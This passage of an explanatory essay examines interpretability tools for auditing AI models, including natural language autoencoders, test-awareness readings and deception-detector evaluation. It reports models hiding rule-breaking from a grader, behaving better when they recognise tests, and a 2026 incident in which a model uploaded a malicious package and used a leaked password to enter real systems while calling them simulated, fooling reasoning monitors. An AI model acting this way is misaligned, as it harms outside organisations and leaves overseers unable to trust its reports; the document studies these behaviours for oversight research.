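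Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent. Agents often used a tool five to ten times and then went back to chatting. They struggled to pick out the relevant entries in a list of features, and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour without realising it was what they were looking for. An experienced person might do better with the same list, so these scores depend on the agent as well as the map.

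### Recognition of tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before a release, auditors also need to know whether a model's good behaviour in tests depends on recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic used features to study this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The system card reports that features for fake or suspicious content responded more strongly to Anthropic's test scenarios over the later stages of training. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

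The steering result matters more than the growth of the features, because a model could notice that a scenario looks artificial without acting any differently. Steering suggests that this recognition accounted for some of the good behaviour. But besides making a test seem real, suppressing a feature for fakery could make the model more gullible in general or disrupt its thinking. Comparing the effect with that of equally strong changes to unrelated features can rule out general disruption, but not gullibility.

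### Reading activations in words

These audits all need a feature for the relevant concept, but a natural language autoencoder doesn't, because it describes each activation in text. It consists of two copies of the model being studied, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As with an SAE, training lowers the average squared error, measured here after scaling every activation to length 1. The reconstructor learns directly from this error, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It generates several descriptions of an activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that led to a lower error.

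A low reconstruction error doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, and in some early runs the descriptions became nonsense while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning then raises the fraction of variance explained from about 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

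The summaries may still have influenced how the descriptions sound. The prompt asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text, and the paper acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases. So a description isn't evidence that the model had a thought just because it reads like one.

NLAs have been good at suggesting hypotheses that investigators can check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model were representing the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. The team therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

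In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The team then built an attribution graph, in which a feature for numbers ending in 91 had more influence on the reply than one for numbers ending in 92. The feature map was slower to use but could trace a cause, which an NLA can't do. The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the wrongly reported result, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

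The clearest example of concealed cheating comes from Claude Mythos Preview. During a training task that prohibited macros, the model used one and put a variable in the script stating that it had used none. The NLA described the model as reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning. An auditor could have caught the false statement by reading the script, so the NLA added only a possible motive.

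### Test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Of the 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, seven tested alignment and nine tested capability. For each transcript, the team chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe them. They counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if a grading model found such awareness in any of the descriptions. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in ten evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never stated that it was being tested.

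Anthropic gives rates of 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% for real conversations in Claude's public chat service. SWE-bench is well known, and some descriptions mention it by name. This makes the 26% less worrying, because a model can recognise a famous set of problems without suspecting a trap.

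Using 50 tokens makes the count sensitive to false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts. It flagged only two of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, so its false alarm rate per description in normal use must be much lower than 3%.

To test whether the readings follow the model's suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from a direction that represents being tested. The readings rose and fell as expected in all six evaluations they tried. This is a fairly weak check, because the NLA was reading a signal that the researchers had put into the activations. In a more convincing check, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small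 enough to be chance.

The NLA also missed some cases of test awareness. In the blackmail test, suspicion appeared in the model's responses more often than the NLA detected it. The small sample, fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, explains only part of this gap, because even the tokens next to an open statement of suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. A rate of 16% is useful for comparing two tests, or two versions of one test, but not as an estimate of how often the model suspects a test.

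### NLAs in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to agents playing the game with the hidden objective. According to Anthropic, agents that had an NLA but no training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

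A 13% success rate can be useful if investigators can recognise a correct report, because ten independent runs would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one. At a success rate of 3% or less, that chance would be at most 26%. Investigators would still have to pick out the right report from about nine wrong ones, perhaps by testing each report's predictions about the model's behaviour.

The setting helped the NLA in two ways. The team chose a layer where earlier researchers had already found a feature for reward-model bias, and explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the invented study and could have named it partly from that training rather than from the activation. This hardly matters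 to an auditor who only wants to discover the secret, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know what a particular activation contained.

Searching the training data still worked better when agents knew where to look. Agents with access to only the early training text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so an NLA gave them no benefit. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA helped them. The NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the model's odd habits.

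### Invented explanations

An NLA can describe things that aren't in the text. For a short poem about a rabbit, it referred to lines the poem did not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by having another model check the claims against the text Opus 4.6 had read. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA might correctly name the dynasty and then mention a source the passage never cited. False claims were common, and further training did not make them less common.

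The team found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, or if deleting it makes the reconstruction worse. The second sign holds only on average and is unreliable for any single claim.

Both signs come from claims about the text, which anyone can check. Safety investigators mostly care about claims about what the model believes or intends, and there are no known correct answers to check those against. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer a likely motive from the situation instead of reading one from the activation. A probe or an SAE feature is much less able to add information that isn't in the activation, because it can only multiply and add its inputs.

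NLAs also require a lot of computing power. Training one for Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, after the initial training on summaries. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. For transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, investigators have to choose which parts to read.

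Two related methods, activation oracles and the J-lens, have different weaknesses. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the audited model thinks it is being tested. It was the most useful white-box tool in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues. For models trained in one way, it found the opposition to AI regulation in 88% of runs, while conversation alone found it in none. However, the question can suggest an answer, and rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points in Anthropic's experiments. The J-lens takes far less computing power but is limited to representations it can express in words, known as J-space.

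### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been instructed to attack a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic later found a fourth case. It initially reported that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as they often wrote in their reasoning.

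Anthropic has since withdrawn that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation, and investigators wanted to know whether it believed this.

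Their main internal tools were NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. They found three discrepancies between what Mythos 5 wrote and what the tools showed:

| Evidence | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| NLA descriptions indicated a real environment while the model called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions |
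| T-lens scores were raised for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" when the model called the environment simulated | 11.6% of tokens, against 8.2% in comparable text |
| NLA descriptions indicated rationalisation when the model told questioners that its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers |

None of these is strong. Judging by the comparable text, about 70% of the T-lens signal would have been there anyway. The NLA's "real" is ambiguous. In one example, the model was on a payment page and the NLA's description was that a real checkout page had loaded. That might mean the model represented the page as being on the live internet, or only that the page worked. Estimating how much of the 19% is noise would require the same count from a run in an environment that was actually simulated.

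Anthropic offers an innocent explanation for the rationalisation signal. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have carried on attacking afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text.

A second model, which Anthropic uses for research, provided a comparison. When asked whether it would carry on if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model said no but continued anyway in 210 answers. Ten of these had a stable rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. We would expect this difference if the signal tracks rationalisation. But since only about 5% of the first group had the signal, its absence from the second would be surprising only if that group contained at least around 60 answers.

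The behavioural evidence is more informative. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently once it had committed to a plan.

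Anthropic also replayed the transcript from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often. It abandoned its original route to the upload in every replay only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

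The model was reckless to go ahead despite strong signs that the targets were real, whatever it believed. The replays and internal readings could not show whether it had misled itself or was misreporting what it knew, and Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own. Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The testing organisation METR is now investigating the incidents independently.

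The answer matters for monitoring because the model's false account also misled automated monitors. When Anthropic tried new monitors of written reasoning on the transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the reasoning's claim that the environment was simulated. A detector that read the model's doubts directly, if it has any, could not be misled this way. A more direct test for such doubts would be to find the internal signal for "this is real", raise it during a replay without changing the text, and see whether Mythos 5 stops.

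## Testing a feature-based tool before relying on it

Anthropic could not establish whether Mythos 5 believed its own claim that the internet was a simulation. Anyone testing a deception detector faces the same difficulty repeatedly, because the test needs many cases in which people already know whether the model was deceiving someone.

### Cases with a known answer

To pass, a detector would have to separate deceptive transcripts from honest ones at a threshold chosen beforehand, and the labels would have to remain convincing after other people looked for innocent explanations. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that nobody has the labelled cases for this. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone else a false belief to bring about some outcome.

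Much deceptive behaviour doesn't depend on what the deceiver thinks others believe. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned just that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would play differently if she expected her opponent to call. To tell a habit from a strategy, researchers have to vary what the other party seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

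It can be hard to tell whether a language model is being strategically deceptive. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor did not detect this. The model may have planned to conceal the bias, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some groups. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but they say the question needs investigation. Until then, we can't say whether a detector for strategic deception should go off in this case.

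Role-play also makes dishonesty hard to label. One prompt in MASK, a public benchmark of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there was a breach at a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well and added stage directions about the agent's posture and voice. Under MASK, this would count as dishonest, but the model may have been playing a part, as an actor does, without trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use. All except Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have prompted this suspicion.

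If the deceptive half of a test set is staged and the honest half is ordinary, a classifier can score very well by recognising staged text rather than deception, which makes its score hard to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had features for fake or suspicious content that a classifier could use in this way.

Other apparent lies may be clumsy attempts to follow instructions. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help to make a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie told for a good reason, but it then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to reveal this.

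A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, the researchers found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. Someone who assumed that the belief was unchanged would label its answers as lies.

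Smith and colleagues explain the general difficulty with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of these, we can often work out the third. For example, we know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. In a plain conversation, its only actions are its words, so we cannot check what it says against what else it does. Agents that use tools give better evidence, and Smith and colleagues are hopeful about studying them. But the replays of the Mythos 5 incident provided plenty of this evidence and still did not settle what the model believed.

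Researchers could instead label a case as deceptive when the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. These labels are generally clear, but every deceptive case in the test set then contains written reasoning about deceiving someone, so a detector could pass by picking up that language. An internal monitor is most useful when the model deceives without writing about it, and a test built this way either has no such cases or counts them as honest.

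A team could instead try to detect all lies, strategic or not. Lies in general are easier to elicit, and the team could question the model after a task and run the detector on its answers. But a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so labeling an answer as a lie still depends on what the model believes.

A developer can get further by choosing something it can check, such as whether a coding agent reports that its tests passed when the log available to it shows that they failed. The developer can label that report false without settling what the agent intended. Smith and colleagues see value in targets like this, which are harder to fake than a vague notion of deception, though they warn that a solution might tell us little about strategic deception. A developer with enough logs could run the test for false reports now, but the field still lacks the cases needed to run it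 for strategic deception.

### Models trained to deceive

Smith and colleagues largely gave up their initial hope that model organisms would avoid the problem. They had hoped this because the people who train a flaw into a model know what it is.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's behavior more directly than its beliefs. Researchers have trained models to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears, and later work suggests that this misbehavior is a reflex rather than part of a plan. A detector that catches it perfectly might therefore have learned to recognize the reflex, which may have nothing in common internally with a plan to deceive.

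Researchers can try to implant a belief in a model by training it on invented documents, as Anthropic did for its auditing game. This doesn't always work, especially when the belief is implausible, and researchers must check the result with the same imperfect methods they use on any other model. A model that confesses as soon as someone asks is a poor stand-in for a capable deceiver, but if researchers train it not to confess, they can't confirm the belief by asking. Smith and colleagues suggest implanting beliefs that show up in other behaviour. For instance, a model can treat the user as a man or a woman in its answers while refusing to say which it assumes.

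Success may also fail to transfer because narrow training may leave traces in the activations, and a detector tuned on model organisms could learn those traces. To rule this out, a team could train control models in the same way on harmless habits, such as a secret fondness for a certain poet, and check that the detector doesn't flag them. It should also tune the detector on some flaws and training methods, then test it on others. Sheshadri and colleagues provide much of the material for this, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, but in their tests an AI agent's success with the same tools depended on how the models had been trained. A detector that passed across all these variations would deserve some trust, but only for detecting flaws that people introduced deliberately.

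### Counting the misses

Suppose the labels are sound and a detector catches all of 100 deceptive cases. Its true miss rate need not be zero. If the rate were 3%, the chance of catching 100 independent cases in a row would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

or just under 5%. So the result supports a miss rate below about 3% at 95% confidence, and nothing better. In general, with no misses in n independent cases, the bound is close to 3/n, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single miss makes things noticeably worse.

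| Independent cases | Misses | Upper bound on the miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 0.1% |

The bound depends on the test cases being independent. If a team writes 30 scenarios and has a language model reword each one 100 times, it has 3,000 transcripts, but the detector may well succeed or fail on all versions of a scenario together. The test is then closer to one with 30 cases, and a perfect score supports a bound of only about 10% on the failure rate. The 56 models in the auditing benchmark would likewise count as 14 cases, one per hidden behaviour, if success depended mainly on the behaviour, and the bound would be about 19%.

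The bound also holds only for the kind of case in the sample. Catching all of three thousand lies told in party games would not establish how well the tool detects an agent editing a log to hide its mistake, and neither would testing it on more party games.

Wrong labels limit how low a miss rate any test can establish. If 1% of 3,000 supposedly deceptive cases are really role-play, a perfect detector will not flag those 30 and will appear to have a miss rate of 1%. The team could examine the 30 and discard the ones that look innocent, but then it would be adjusting the labels to suit the detector. To support a bound of 0.1%, the labels must be wrong less than once in a thousand, and no current set of deception cases is likely to come near that.

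The team also has to count misses at the threshold the monitor will use, because an alarm that goes off on every transcript never misses anything. It therefore has to fix the threshold first, then measure misses and false alarms on fresh data. False alarms are easy to measure because a company has millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless, but deceptive cases for measuring misses are scarce.

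### Cases unlike the ones in the sample

Developers can't test a tool on every danger, so they have to hope it will work on new kinds of cases. Templeton and colleagues expressed this hope in 2024 when they suggested that interpretability might become a "test set for safety". In machine learning, a test set is data held back during training to check how well a model performs on examples it hasn't seen. They thought that examining a model's features might reveal whether a model that seems safe in training would still be safe in use.

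"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives two pieces of evidence that features work on unfamiliar material. Its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were trained only on text, yet some features were also active on images. The insecure-code feature was active on both vulnerable programs and general discussion of security.

The pictures are impressive because an image is very unlike a web page, but they are examples of success, with no count of failures. To measure how well features carry over, we would need a sample of, say, hidden-camera pictures and the share on which the backdoor feature was inactive. A picture of a hidden camera also has the same subject as an essay about hidden cameras, whereas a model can lie without any mention of lying. Later evidence on this point is discouraging, since most of the deception features that DeLeeuw and colleagues examined were inactive while Gemma lied.

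Instances of deception in a model may also have nothing in common internally for a detector to find. Police can sometimes catch liars because many people feel stress when they lie. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector for models needs a similar regularity, and that whether one exists is an open empirical question. They give the example of a chess program that chooses moves by search. It may often play discovered attacks, where one piece moves aside to open a line for another, even though no part of the program represents a discovered attack. If deception arose in a model this way, an observer could still see the pattern in its behaviour, but a map might have no feature for it, however large the dictionary.

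A fair test would use whole kinds of deception that were left out when the detector was tuned. One recent benchmark sorts lies by subject and by the model's reason for telling them, and Smith and colleagues would add the level of deception, from reflex to strategy. Four subjects and four reasons give 16 combinations. A team could tune the detector on the 12 combinations that involve three of the reasons, test it on the four that involve the remaining reason, and repeat this for each reason. The detector would pass if its miss rate stayed under the limit in every combination. Testing this would take at least 1,600 cases in all for a limit of 3%, and about 48,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

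Google DeepMind's comparison was a small version of this test for harmful requests, and the probe did better than the feature classifiers. Nobody can yet run the test for strategic deception, because it requires examples that can be confidently labelled as strategic deception. Smith and colleagues argue that a developer with a detector trained on simple lies couldn't tell whether it was working on strategic ones, and would find it hard to justify an expensive step, such as pausing a deployment, based on its alarms. They do not predict that such a detector would fail.

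### When the model changes

A feature map describes one version of one model, and laboratories change their models every few months. An old map still runs on a fine-tuned model because the layers and the number of dimensions are the same, and it may work fairly well. Google found that most features carry over from a base model to its chat version, and OpenAI used a single map to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice.

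An alarm can go wrong after fine-tuning even if most of the feature map still applies. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and the team sets the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average, for a false positive rate of 0.1%. If fine-tuning raises all these scores by half a standard deviation, the rate becomes 0.48%, and reviewers get nearly five times as many false alarms. A downward shift is worse because it is easy to miss. If the scores of harmful requests have the same spread and drop by half a standard deviation, a detector that caught 95% of them now catches about 87%, and the only visible sign is slightly fewer alarms.

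Fine-tuning can also teach the model something that the old map has no feature for, such as the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game.

A new model needs a new feature map, because its activations may have a different number of dimensions, and even if they don't, the old directions have no particular meaning in it. The team has to train the SAEs again, search for the safety features, check them and set new thresholds. It can't count on finding its old deception feature among the new ones, given how few features recurred when Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed. A probe is much quicker to replace. For either kind of detector, the labelled examples are the main thing the team can reuse. Prompts with a harmful purpose can be run through the new model unchanged, but transcripts of the old model deceiving someone are less useful, because the new model may deceive people in other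 ways, or not at all in the same situations.

After every change to the model, the team tests the monitor by rerunning a fixed set of harmful and harmless cases at the old threshold. The monitor passes if both error rates stay within their limits. The comparisons of features with probes don't show whether a monitor would still work after such a change, because they tested each detector on the model that had supplied its training activations. Anthropic seems to be considering the wider problem. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it now assesses the effects of significant algorithmic advances on safety and monitorability before building them into training.

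Training a model against a monitor, or deliberately evading the monitor, can make it unreliable even if it did well in earlier tests.

### The debate over reliance

A tool would have to pass all of these tests to fulfill the most ambitious hopes for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described some of those hopes in 2025, when he argued that understanding models from the inside was urgent. He wrote that people could at that point find a jailbreak only by trying it. If they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. He added that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes uses, in finance for example, because they can't set firm limits on how it will behave.

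Blocking *all* jailbreaks requires completeness, which is where feature maps are weakest. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's negative results, Marks used "enumerative safety" to describe plans that depend on exhaustive and highly accurate knowledge of a model's computation. He accepted that people who had valued SAEs as a step towards this should now think less of them. He had never needed enumerative safety himself, and thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. One of the DeepMind researchers had come to see SAEs as something like a clustering method, good for suggesting hypotheses. He added that methods that don't use the model's internals often explain its behaviour well enough, and that SAEs take substantial resources before anyone can use them. But he thought it plausible that the methods that don't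 use internals would stop being enough.

Neel Nanda's change of mind about SAEs is informative because his team had put so much work into them. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving its scores for reconstructing activations interpretably. That changed when the team began to ask what it could do with the technique. In his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* lists among the critiques of the field, Nanda argued that interpretability can't reliably find deceptive AI on its own but can be one layer of defence among several.

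On the layered view, a monitor is worth adding if it catches cases that the others miss. This is a more modest test, and a developer can actually run it. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning catches 90 of 100 bad cases and a feature-based monitor catches 60. The feature-based monitor adds a lot if it catches eight of the ten cases that the first missed, and very little if it catches none of them. We can't tell which from its overall catch rate. The Mythos 5 incident fooled monitors of written reasoning, so similar cases may be a good place to look for this benefit, but nobody has shown that an internal monitor would have flagged the incident.

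Anthropic has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind, a year later and for partly different reasons. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and towards describing a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction. While Google's team had stressed disappointing results, Lindsey mostly stresses that the work is needed, because models' written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to their thinking and there are real incidents to investigate. He wants his team to improve and evaluate white-box monitors as well as deploy them, which implies that the evaluation is unfinished.

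Amodei and Nanda therefore disagree less than headlines about the field suggest. They could both be right, since Amodei writes about what a working tool would make possible and how badly people need one, while Nanda writes about how reliable such a tool is likely to be. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and that risk is greatest where people most want an answer.

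### Internal evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors and said their first work would complement its own safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but finds the arrangement falls short of the pledge, because their access depends on what each evaluation needs.

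Apollo Research, one of the four, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims. Internal evidence could be relevant to each claim.

| Claim | What internal evidence could add |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Features that grow between training checkpoints, as the toxic persona did in GPT-4o |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Signs that the model behaved well because it recognised a test |
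| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Alarms, or their absence, on the company's own traffic |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Measured miss rates, including on cases where the model writes nothing incriminating |

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the one about detection. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has attempted subversion, and the monitor has raised no alarm. If the monitor would catch half of such attempts, the suspicion should fall to about 5%. If it would catch 95%, the suspicion should fall to about 0.6%. If nobody knows what share it would catch, the lack of an alarm can't support any particular figure. Without a few hundred good test cases to measure that share, a company could run a monitor on every job for a year and learn almost nothing from it.

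Goodfire, another of the assessors, will analyse model internals, and one of its main aims is to monitor training runs. The method is well suited to this because developers can compare checkpoints on the same prompts. The results will probably be at least partly public. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something its employees said, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

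Governments may come to ask for evidence of this kind. Amodei has proposed requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and letting regulators block models with unacceptable risks. According to Vishal Mathur's *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want developers to demonstrate safeguards before they cross each new threshold of capability. Either rule would need a standard for what a monitor has to demonstrate. A developer could already meet part of such a standard by reporting a fixed detector's miss rate and false positive rate on named kinds of behaviour, along with the number of independent cases and the model version.

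Evidence from a model's internals can already do more to refute a safety case than to support one. If an investigator finds a feature that suggests concealment and then confirms from the logs that the model hid what it did, that single case refutes the claim that no model has attempted subversion, however many other cases the map would have missed. But a developer who wants to use a monitor's lack of alerts as evidence of safety has to know how many cases the map would miss.
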